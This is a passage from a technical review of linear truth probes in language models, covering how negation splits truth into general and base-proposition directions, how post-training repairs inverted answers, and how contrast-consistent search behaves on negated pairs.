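Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, looked for these directions in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B without using truth labels. For each city, they took the activations of four statements, which name either the correct country or an incorrect one, with or without "not". Their method finds directions along which the four activations differ strongly but cancel when added together. The truth of the full statement, the truth of its base proposition, and its polarity all have this property, because each is positive for two of the four statements and negative for the other two.

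The first direction Schouten and Bloem found separated true from false statements, the second separated true from false base propositions, and the third separated affirmative from negated statements. These correspond to t_G, t_P and polarity. The interesting result is that each direction matched one meaningful distinction. If t_G and t_P had overlapped heavily and been similar in strength, the method would probably have returned mixtures of them. The method always returns orthogonal directions, so the orthogonality that Schouten and Bloem emphasise is not a discovery about Llama-2.

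The method ranks directions by the strength of the contrast, so in this layer the contrast was stronger for a statement's truth than for the truth of its base proposition. A probe trained on affirmative city statements should therefore transfer to negated ones. Yet in the same model, Bao and colleagues' affirmative-trained probes failed to transfer on all six topics. They may have used a different layer, or transfer may work differently for their topics than for cities. The failure doesn't show that Llama-2-7B lacks a direction that works for both polarities.

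The balance was the other way round in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small model in which Vicidomini found almost complete inversion. Vicidomini wrote each fact in all four forms and calculated separate truth directions for affirmative and negated statements. The cosine between them was −0.415, which is an angle of about 115 degrees. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 that they are at right angles and −1 that they are opposite.) If t_G and t_P are orthogonal, the cosine also reveals their relative lengths:

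cosine = (|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²)

A value of −0.415 means that t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G, close to the long t_P in the four-point example. An angle of 115 degrees, though far short of 180, can still almost completely reverse an AUROC if the scores of true and false statements don't overlap much. As expected, t_G ranked the negated statements well, with an AUROC of 0.954 on facts that Vicidomini had not used to calculate it.

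Vicidomini then looked for the direction in which true and false statements differ most, using pairs of both polarities without polarity labels. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. Both statements in each pair had the same polarity, so polarity cancelled out and can't explain the result. The result follows from the equation if t_P is longer than t_G. A method that searches for the largest difference between true and false statements can therefore find the truth of the base proposition instead of the truth of the statement itself. This is a risk for probes trained on contrast pairs without labels.

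These results come from layers 14 and 15, halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B's 28 layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_G had caught up with t_P by layer 12 of 32, a little over a third of the way through. A depth that is safe in one model may therefore not be safe in another. Vicidomini chose layer 14 for its excellent performance on affirmative statements, but that layer inverted the negated ones.

### Universal across models or across layers?

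Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional picture isn't universal, because it describes only the layers in which the model is passing from one signal to the other. They note that Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, where t_G and t_P are equally strong. A few layers earlier or later, one of the two directions would have dominated.

The two papers use "universal" differently. In *Truth is Universal*, it means that the same representation occurs in several language models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, which the abstract names. Poulis and colleagues ask whether that representation persists across the layers of one model. Both can be right, since many models could form the same representation in some layers and change it in later ones. But the layer-by-layer evidence counts against treating two directions of similar strength as the final form in which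 a model represents truth.

Poulis and colleagues report the shares for only one model, but their account fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B, where the affirmative and negated directions turn from opposed to aligned. In the cosine formula, this means that t_P starts out much longer than t_G and ends up much shorter. The same transition therefore appears in a second model, which differs in size and training data.

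Even at the transition, t_G and t_P together account for only about half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and two thirds at layer 12. Some of the remainder could be specific to a topic or task, which would affect how general the general truth direction is.

### How general is the general direction?

The direction t_G is called "general" because it applies to both affirmative and negated statements, but a belief probe would also have to work on other kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues tested this in four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative city statements at layer 25 transferred well to negated statements and to pairs of claims joined by "and". It did much worse on claims that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund".

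Training on a simpler counting task didn't help. A probe trained on claims about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on claims about five, whereas a probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained some information about whether the five-city claims were true, but along a different direction. Poulis and colleagues suspect that the model checks each city separately in the two-city claims instead of counting, which would explain why probes for those claims resemble probes for simple facts.

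The results for arithmetic were more mixed. Probes trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" averaged an AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25 on simple, negated and joined city statements. These probes can't have learned associations between cities and countries, so this transfer is better evidence of a shared truth signal than transfer between two sets of city statements. But the probes did considerably worse on two-step sums, and worse still on three-step sums. Truth directions for sums were also much less developed in the middle layers than those for cities, so a layer past the transition for city statements may still be too early for arithmetic.

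The wording around a statement also affects the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes on activations at the end of the prompt. For simple facts, the new directions were nearly orthogonal to those from bare statements. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference, but leaving out "Answer" brought the directions back close to the originals. One explanation is that the activation after "Answer" helps produce the reply, while the one at the end of the statement summarises the preceding text.

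Changes other than negation can also rotate a truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions for statements with and without added context in four models. The directions were roughly orthogonal in early layers and converged in the middle layers. This resembles the pattern for negation, although context needn't reverse anything. Truth directions found in early layers seem to depend heavily on the form of the input, so a probe would be safer in the middle or later layers even if no one planned to use it on negated text.

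### Could the reversal be a side effect of encoding XORs?

t_P could be one of many XORs that models encode, with no special role in processing negation, rather than a representation of the base proposition. The sign of its contribution is the product of truth and polarity, which makes it the XOR of the two. Marks's experiment with "Alice" and "not" in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggests that models encode the XOR of any two features.

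Marks considered a model that represents two features and their XOR along three orthogonal directions, all equally strong. If a probe learns the first feature from data in which the second never changes, its direction will be an equal mixture of the first feature and the XOR. When the second feature changes, the XOR reverses relative to the first feature, and the probe's accuracy drops to 50%. If the features are truth and negation, this setup gives the equation from *Truth is Universal* with t_G and t_P of equal length.

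But the argument also applies to any other feature that stays constant in the probe's training data. If it were right, a truth probe trained on statements that begin with "Alice:" should fail on statements that begin with "Bob:". In Marks's experiment, that probe transferred well, while transfer from affirmative to negated statements was much worse. A general tendency to encode XORs can't explain why negation hurts transfer so much more than a change of speaker does.

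Differences in strength could explain the reversal. Marks ranked the directions in LLaMA-2-13B's activations by how much the statements varied along them. The presence of "not" showed up in the first direction and "Alice" in the third, but their XOR appeared only from the sixth onward. A weak XOR would tilt a probe's direction slightly without preventing the probe from transferring. By contrast, t_P is strong. It accounted for almost four times as much variance as t_G at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and was the dominant difference in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

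It remains unclear why a model would encode useless XORs. Marks first considered whether any deep network might produce them by chance, but rejected this explanation after repeating the experiment on a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights. Some probes in these experiments scored far below 50%, which Marks later traced to how a small dataset had been split into training and test statements. Marks gave most weight to the possibility that a probe can add up weak signals from many useful features that happen to correlate with the XOR.

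One reply to the post proposed interference. If the same attention heads carry information about two features, the features compete, and the model represents each one slightly differently when the other is present. A probe could detect that difference even though the model never computed the XOR for its own sake. Both explanations predict weak XORs, which fits the Alice example well but not the dominant t_P of early layers. Even the basic finding may not hold everywhere. Another reader tried a similar experiment on a different model and could detect each of two features with over 90% accuracy, but their XOR with at most 75%.

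The order in which the directions emerge across layers is further evidence against treating t_P as a by-product. A model can't combine truth with polarity before it has represented truth, yet t_P is already strong in layers where t_G is still weak. It is more natural to treat the base proposition and polarity as the inputs and truth as their XOR. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote a critical study of contrast-consistent search, suggested in the replies that a model may need to combine "not" with other features to capture its effect, so some XORs could be useful and others accidental. Marks agreed that models might have learned to do this routinely whenever "not" appears.

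The XOR account is therefore a bigger challenge to t_G than to t_P. If a model routinely combines features with "not", a probe could find t_G even if no later computation used it. The growing strength of t_G is evidence against this explanation, because accidental XORs should stay faint. A model may also learn truth because it helps predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. Telling the two apart helps predict such text, and the model developed a linear truth signal. An XOR of "Alice" and "not" would not help in this way. Still, this was a toy model, and large models may have learned their truth directions for other reasons.

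Interventions could distinguish between the accounts more directly. One experiment would add t_P to the early-layer activation for "Paris is not in Spain", a true statement whose base proposition is false. If later layers use t_P as an input to negation, the model should behave as though Paris were in Spain and judge the statement false. If t_P is an accidental XOR, the model's answer should barely change. Similarly, adding t_G to the later-layer activation for a false negated statement should make the model judge it true, but only if the model uses that direction.

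## Why do models answer wrongly when a probe can read the truth?

A base model can answer "False" to almost every negated statement even when a probe on its activations perfectly separates the true ones from the false ones. Laubrock found this in two of six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and compared all six with their post-trained versions to see what changes when the answers improve.

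The experiment used 748 pairs of negated city statements from Marks and Tegmark. Each pair had one true statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", and one false statement. The prompt asked whether the statement was true or false and ended with "Answer:". The model's score for a statement was the log probability of "True" minus that of "False", averaged over two versions of the prompt that named the options in opposite orders. The probes read the activation at the end of the same prompt, two thirds of the way through the layers.

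### Telling bias from inversion

Laubrock measured both the probes and the answers with d′ ("d-prime"), which psychologists use to describe how well a person tells two kinds of stimulus apart:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

The function z(p) gives the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. An AUROC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, 0.76 gives 1 and 0.24 gives −1. When the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, d′ is the difference in standard deviations described earlier. A perfect AUROC would make d′ infinite, so Laubrock sets a cap, which is 4.54 for 748 pairs. Differences near the cap look larger than they are, because a d′ of 3.36 already means an AUROC of 0.99.

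A bias towards "False" can't make d′ negative. Suppose two true statements score −1 and −2 and two false ones score −3 and −4. All four are below zero, so the model answers "False" every time and gets half of them right. But the true statements score higher, so moving the threshold to −2.5 would make every answer correct. Now swap the scores, so that the true statements have −3 and −4. The model gives the same four answers, but no threshold gets more than half of them right. A negative d′ therefore means that something about the true statements pushes their scores down.

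### Six models before and after post-training

The table gives d′ for the negated statements. Supervised fine-tuning is an early stage of post-training, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. A dash means the developer released no version from that stage.

| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, after supervised fine-tuning | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
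| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |

OLMo 2 and Apertus both judged the affirmative city statements almost perfectly, so missing knowledge can't explain their errors on the negated ones. Both base models answered "False" to nearly every negated statement, but correcting this bias wouldn't have helped much. OLMo 2's d′ of 0.80 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.71, and with normally distributed scores even the best threshold would get only about 66% of the answers right. Apertus usually ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC of 0.27. Supervised fine-tuning fixed the errors in both models, and later stages changed little.

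The Gemma base models are harder to judge because they assigned only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability to "True" and "False" combined, so they would usually have written something else. The OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models had no problem to fix. Laubrock suggests this may be because their pretraining data already contained text resembling instructions.

Post-training made much less difference to the models' answers about affirmative statements covering a wide range of facts. OLMo 2's answers had a d′ of 1.79 before post-training and 1.84 after, compared with 2.15 for the probe on the base model. The answers already separated true from false statements nearly as well as the probe did, so the main limit was the model's knowledge. But post-training doesn't always narrow the gap between answers and probes. When Laubrock asked the same models whether German texts were written by a person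 or an AI, probes separated the texts well, but post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average.

### What a probe trained on affirmative statements picks up

Laubrock trained and tested the probes in the table on negated statements. Probes trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones backwards in the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, with a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43. After supervised fine-tuning, new probes trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones correctly, with a d′ of +0.69 in OLMo 2 and +3.05 in Apertus. In the previous section's terms, t_P outweighed t_G at the end of the prompt in the base models, and fine-tuning reversed this.

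In the Apertus base model, both the answers and the probe were inverted, so the answers may have followed the same direction as the probe. That explanation doesn't fit the OLMo 2 base model, where the probe was inverted but the answers were better than chance. Laubrock didn't test whether answers and probe agreed statement by statement.

The change in transfer seems to conflict with *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that post-training largely preserves the truth direction. A probe trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B classified city statements in the instruct version with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the instruct model's own probe. But the six datasets were almost entirely affirmative. The direction for affirmative statements can stay the same while the activations of negated statements move relative to it. Developers who reuse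 a base model's probe after post-training would therefore need to test it again on negated statements, even if it still works on affirmative ones.

### Where fine-tuning makes the difference

Model stitching runs the lower layers of one version of a model and passes the result to the upper layers of another version. This works without adjustment because both versions started from the same pretrained weights. Laubrock stitched together the base and fine-tuned versions of two 32-layer models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, and measured d′ on 300 pairs. The maximum possible d′ on these pairs is 4.15.

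| Layers taken from the base model | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.20 | 4.15 |
| first 8 | 3.76 | 4.15 |
| first 16 | 0.38 | −0.94 |
| all | 0.63 | −0.87 |

Replacing the first 8 fine-tuned layers with base layers did no harm, but replacing the first 16 removed the repair completely. The weights responsible for the repair are therefore mostly in layers 9 to 16. Apertus reached 4.15 when its first 12 layers were fine-tuned and the 20 above them were base layers. *How Language Models Process Negation* attributes many errors to attention shortcuts in late layers, but any shortcuts in those 20 layers didn't prevent correct answers on this task.

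Stitching results are uncertain too, because a hybrid can behave unlike either of the models it combines. For example, OLMo 2 with 8 base layers did better than the fully fine-tuned model. Stitching also changes every position in the prompt at once, so it can't show whether fine-tuning changed the activations of the statement or of the text around it.

Laubrock used activation patching to distinguish between these possibilities. This is the copying technique from earlier sections, except that the activations come from another version of the model reading the same prompt. In both OLMo 2 and Apertus, copying the fine-tuned model's layer-16 activations into the base model at the positions after the statement ("Answer with one word" and "Answer:") repaired the base model completely.

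The two models differed at lower layers. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's activations at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, even though all the layers above were the base model's. In Apertus, copying the statement's activations never transferred more than 23%, while copying the activations at the positions after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, whereas in Apertus it seems to have mostly changed how a negated statement is processed at later positions.

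The first prompt placed the question before the statement, so OLMo 2 might have represented the statement differently only because it had been asked to judge it. Laubrock repeated the experiment with the statement first. Activations at the statement then can't depend on the question, because tokens can't attend to later ones. These activations still transferred 75% of the improvement in OLMo 2 at layer 12, but none in Apertus. The base models did even worse with this prompt, with a d′ of −0.14 for OLMo 2 and −2.13 for Apertus.

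The results from the Gemma models didn't settle which pattern is more typical. The statement's activations transferred at most 19% of the improvement in the 4B model and 45% in the 12B model. A third of the way through the 12B model's layers, the instruction and question before the statement carried most of the improvement. In all four models, the positions after the statement carried nearly all of it from about the middle of the network. These results show where the difference is at a given layer, but the computation that produced it may have happened elsewhere, because the positions after the statement have by then collected information from it.

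### What the fine-tuning data could have taught

The conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 include 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, and Laubrock estimates about 2,300 for Apertus. A search found no requests to judge whether an AI had written a text, the task on which post-training made the answers worse. This fits the idea that models improve at the judgments they are trained to make, but a text search can miss examples and can't show which examples caused the improvement.

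A training experiment on the authorship task gives better evidence. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2's base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news articles. On new articles, d′ was −0.30 without the judgments and 4.28 with them. With randomly labelled judgments, it was only 0.13. But training on the correct labels also lowered d′ on short chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58, because features that mark AI-written news can mark human-written chat. A small set of examples can therefore determine how a model answers, and can also reverse its ordering of another kind of text.

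The fix for negation may be similarly narrow. The post-trained Gemma 3 12B reached the cap on the negated city statements, yet it repeated its original answer to about half of Yoon and colleagues' negated questions, even though it had registered the "not". In the cases it got right, adding "not" shifted the activation at the end of the prompt in nearly the same direction whatever the question, and subtracting that shift restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. Judging a negated statement and finding an alternative answer appear to be partly separate skills.

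### Thresholds, calibration and separate pathways

Some gaps between probes and answers arise simply because the model favors one answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of the conclusions were invalid, most of them because a polarity had been flipped. The model answered "YES" every time. But the difference between its scores for "YES" and "NO" had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for a probe, so the model's output probabilities already contained nearly all the information the probe could read. Moving the threshold on that difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

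Laubrock objects that a misplaced threshold can't explain answers that are ordered backwards. Villuri and colleagues found such a case themselves when they told the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to answer with arbitrary letters instead of "YES" and "NO". With one order of the options, its AUROC fell to 0.03, which no threshold could repair. The two explanations apply to different failures, and the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus show both failures, a strong bias and a poor or inverted ordering.

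Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, had earlier questioned whether a model "lies" when its answer disagrees with a probe. They compared the answers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J with linear probes on three datasets of questions and factual claims, and sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were. They call a disagreement confabulation when the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. They call it "deception" when the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, but they don't claim that the model intends to deceive. Such cases were common in only one dataset, where the probe also made many errors.

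Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration: their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. But the answers also contained information that the probes missed. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe 88.6%, while a weighted average of their probabilities reached 90.5%. If the answers were only a degraded copy of what the probe reads, averaging the two shouldn't improve accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that probes and answers rely on partly different pathways through the model.

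The comparison also favoured the probes because they were trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of examples, its answers beat the probe's on two of the three datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points. Calibration can't explain why models invert their answers to negated statements, because making a model more or less confident doesn't change the order of its scores. Separate pathways could explain it if the answer depends mostly on word association and the probe relies on something else.

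The gap between a model's answers and a probe's may be largest where the plausible answer differs from the true one. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that Qwen2-7B's own probability that an answer is true had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary datasets, about as good as a simple probe. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the model's AUROC was 0.48, compared with 0.93 for the probe. Plausibility and truth also differ in negated statements about cities, because the false ones contain the familiar pairing of city and country.

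### Does the model hold the truth, or does the probe supply it?

Laubrock takes the perfect probe scores to mean that the base models have combined the fact with the negation by the end of the prompt but don't use the result when they answer. The scores don't establish this, because a probe trained only on negated statements can read the truth of the base proposition and reverse it. The same problem applied to Poulis and colleagues' early-layer probes.

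If the Apertus base model's activations contained only the truth of the base proposition, that would explain all three of its results. A probe trained on negated statements would be perfect, a probe trained on affirmative ones would be inverted, and answers based on the same signal would be inverted too. The explanation for OLMo 2 is less clear, since its answers were somewhat better than chance with one prompt and slightly worse with the other. Patching also suggests that "misread" describes OLMo 2 poorly. Copying the base model's activations for the statement into the fine-tuned model cut d′ from 3.09 to 1.38 at layer 12, so at least part of the problem was in how the base model represented the statement.

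Training one probe on both affirmative and negated statements, as suggested earlier for Llama's early layers, would help show whether the base models had combined the fact with the negation by the end of the prompt.

Even if they had, the answers might not depend on the result. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) counts a representation as a belief only if the model uses it, among other criteria, and there is little evidence that the base models do. When Laubrock shifted the activation at the end of the prompt along the direction that separates true from false negated statements, the fine-tuned models' answers moved the right way, and by more than when he used control directions. In the base models, the effect was no larger than for the controls. But this direction is the average difference between true and false statements at the position that produces the answer. If the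 answer depends roughly linearly on that activation, the shift must reproduce the difference already present in the answers, so the experiment adds little. Laubrock did not shift the activations at the statement itself, which would be an independent test.

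## How do probes learn from a statement and its negation?

Researchers trained most of the probes described so far on statements they had labelled true or false. People can only label facts they already know, but belief probes would be most useful for questions nobody can check. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs no labels. It looks for a direction along which the two members of a contrast pair get opposite scores, on the assumption that few features other than truth reverse between them.

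### The algorithm

Burns and colleagues start from yes-or-no questions and make each one into a contrast pair by adding both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". CCS then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on both texts and save the activation at the last token of each.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.
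3. Train a linear probe to minimise the loss described below.
4. Decide which end of the probe's direction means "true".

Step 2 is needed because the two texts differ most obviously in the answer word. A probe that gave every "Yes" a probability of 1 and every "No" a probability of 0 would satisfy the rule perfectly without detecting whether the statement is true. After the subtraction, a linear probe's average score is the same for both groups, so it can't put all of one group above zero and all of the other below.

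If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" texts, the loss for a pair has two parts:

consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

CCS adds them and averages over all pairs. Some invented scores for the question about cats show how this works:

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 |
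| good, but reversed | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 |
| undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| accepts both answers | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.4900 | 0.6400 | 1.1300 |
| rejects both answers | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.9025 | 0.0004 | 0.9029 |

A probe that assigns a probability of 0.5 to both a statement and its negation is perfectly consistent, so Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss to rule it out. The confidence loss wouldn't work alone, because a probe can minimise it by rejecting both the statement and its negation every time.

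The good probe and its reverse have the same loss, which is why step 4 is necessary. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate on the test set, so the accuracies they report depend on a little label information and can't fall below 50%. They also describe a way to identify the false group without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. Whichever group the probe puts this new statement in is the false one. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used conjunctions this way to make CCS fully unsupervised, though this only works if the model can evaluate "and".

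### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging film reviews, sorting news by topic and answering commonsense questions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Answers" refers to the model's own answers, with the threshold moved so that the model chooses each option half the time.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
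|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Top principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

CCS beat the models' answers by four points on average but fell well short of a probe trained with labels. The simpler method in the third row replaces the two losses with the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. It did almost as well as CCS, which suggests that much of the success came from the contrast pairs rather than the losses.

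GPT-J is the only model in the table built like today's large language models, which process text from left to right. CCS reached just 62% on it. Bashkansky et al. investigated this weakness and improved the results on such models.

Burns and colleagues also put a series of absurd answers before each question, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the Moon. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed at about 83%. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the extra text itself may have caused the drop, and the gap doesn't establish that the model represented the right answers while giving wrong ones. CCS was also less robust when it read UnifiedQA's decoder, the half that writes the answer, where its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

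### Most of these pairs contain no "not"

The two texts in each of these pairs give different answers, such as "Yes" and "No", or "positive" and "negative" for a film review. "No" denies a proposition, as "not" does, but a left-to-right model processes the two differently. When the answer comes last, the two texts have identical activations before it and first differ at the token the probe reads. A "not" comes earlier, so attention has to carry its effect to the last word.

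The choice of pair also determines which signals the consistency loss can exclude. The table marks two signals that a probe might pick up from questions and answers:

| Text | Is the answer correct? | Does it agree with the base proposition? |
|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? Yes | + | + |
| Is Paris in France? No | − | − |
| Is it true that Paris is not in France? Yes | − | + |
| Is it true that Paris is not in France? No | + | − |

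Both signals reverse between "Yes" and "No", so both satisfy the consistency loss. But a probe that learned the second would ignore "not" and get every negated question wrong. Adding negated questions to the training set wouldn't help, because the loss only compares "Yes" with "No" for the same question.

A statement and its negation make a more useful pair here. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" share a base proposition, so a probe that responds to the truth of that proposition gives both the same score and breaks the rule. Pairs that name different countries don't rule out such a probe, because the truth of the base proposition changes with the country. Vicidomini's search for the largest difference within such pairs found t_P instead of t_G.

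### What a pair with "not" leaves to find

The two-direction model from *Truth is Universal* lets us work out what CCS should find in pairs that use "not". What follows is a calculation from that model, not an experimental result. Let τ be +1 if the affirmative statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let q be the constant effect of polarity on the activation. Then:

affirmative: μ + q + τ · t_G + τ · t_P

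negated: μ − q − τ · t_G + τ · t_P

Only the t_G term changes sign, because the two statements share a base proposition. If half of the affirmative statements are true, τ averages zero and the group means are μ + q and μ − q. Subtracting them leaves:

a⁺ = τ · t_G + τ · t_P

a⁻ = −τ · t_G + τ · t_P

The two signals now separate completely:

a⁺ − a⁻ = 2τ · t_G

a⁺ + a⁻ = 2τ · t_P

With no threshold shift, the two probabilities sum to one exactly when the scores sum to zero. For a probe with direction w, this requires w · t_P = 0. The consistency loss therefore penalises any direction with a nonzero w · t_P, however long t_P is, while the confidence loss is lower for directions with a large w · t_G. If t_G and t_P are orthogonal, the best direction within their plane is t_G. With the long t_P from the earlier four-point example, a probe along t_G that scores the pair +3 and −3 has a loss of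 0.002. The direction learned from affirmative statements has an average loss of 0.85, which is worse than that of a probe that assigns both statements a probability of 0.5.

If a layer has no t_G, the difference between the two activations contains no truth signal. CCS will still return a direction, and it may reach a low loss by using some other difference between the two statements. CCS would therefore be risky to use on the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where t_G is weak.

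The calculation assumes that t_G and t_P are the same for every pair. This is at best roughly right, since they left a third to a half of the truth-related variance in that model unexplained. The calculation also assumes that "not" adds the same vector to every statement. If its effect varies between statements, subtracting the mean doesn't fully remove it, and a probe could use what remains.

The assumption of balanced labels doesn't matter much unless the imbalance is extreme. If τ averages m instead of zero, τ − m replaces τ in the formulas. When 90% of the affirmative statements are true, m is 0.8, so the signal is 0.2 for true statements and −1.8 for false ones, and its sign is still correct. When all of them are true, the signal is zero.

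Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using "Yes" and "No" pairs about solutions to school maths problems. The same reasoning predicts that CCS should fail if all the training solutions are correct or all are incorrect. CCS did significantly worse when they were all correct, but when they were all incorrect, it did as well as with balanced data or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. The calculation assumes that the model represents every false statement with the same strength. Perhaps the model represents some errors as more clearly wrong than others, in which case some of the signal would survive the subtraction.

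### A high accuracy on pairs can hide inverted transfer

CCS makes its prediction by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and answering "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. This is the same as answering "Yes" whenever p⁺ is greater than p⁻, so only the difference between the two scores matters. In the two-direction model that difference is:

w · (a⁺ − a⁻) = 2τ (w · t_G)

Because the t_P term cancels, any direction whose overlap with t_G has the correct sign will sort every pair correctly, even if it overlaps far more with t_P.

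In the four-point example with the long t_P, the probe trained on affirmative statements correctly scores "in France" above "not in France" (3.25 to 1.25) and "not in Spain" above "in Spain" (−1.25 to −3.25). Its accuracy on pairs is 100%, although its AUROC on negated statements alone is 0. High accuracy on pairs is therefore poor evidence that a probe does not depend on t_P. Researchers would need to evaluate the probe on negated statements separately, as they do when testing transfer.

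This may also help explain why even random probes can be fairly accurate on contrast pairs, as reported in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a critical follow-up to the original work. A random direction will almost always overlap a little with t_G, and comparing the two members of a pair removes much of what they share. The post infers that many different probes are accurate and that CCS doesn't find a unique one.

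### CCS on real negations

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on pairs that do use "not", made from the scientific facts and company statements they had used to test labelled classifiers. They again read the last layers of LLaMA-30b, and accuracy was always between 50% and 57%. The table shows the loss and accuracy for one kind of probe, and the average probability it gave to affirmative and negated statements.

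| Layer | Loss | Accuracy (%) | Average, affirmative | Average, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |

The losses are as low as the good probe's loss in the cat example. In layers 56 and 60, the probe had learned which statement contained the negation, the shortcut that subtracting the means should prevent. In layer 52, it had learned another feature that was no more closely related to truth.

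These probes were small neural networks with a hidden layer of 100 units, and subtraction is guaranteed to give both groups the same average score only when the probe is linear. A nonlinear probe can tell the groups apart by their spread or shape. A linear probe could produce averages like 0.99 and 0.01 only if a few extreme scores balanced out all the others. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes from the other methods they tried, so CCS might have failed with a linear probe too, but the figures in the table don't test the calculation above. Nobody has measured t_G in these layers of LLaMA-30b. The results do show that a low loss doesn't mean a probe has found truth.

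CCS did better on the realistic lies that *Truth is Universal* used as a test. According to a summary of that work, CCS had an accuracy of 73% ± 12 points, compared with 79% ± 8 for logistic regression and 95% ± 2 for the classifier built on t_G. The other two methods used labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the CCS losses. The wide spread in CCS's accuracy is also a problem, because a user without labels can't easily tell a good probe from a bad one.

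### Which loss does the work?

Schouten and Bloem trained CCS on nine datasets from 30 random starting points each, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. With activations from the answer word, average accuracy was 99% on cities, 93% on Amazon reviews, 59% on COPA (which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event) and 54% on RTE (which asks whether one text follows from another). To see what each loss contributes, they removed one loss at a time on the five datasets where CCS worked well. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

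| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 99 | 96 | 64 |
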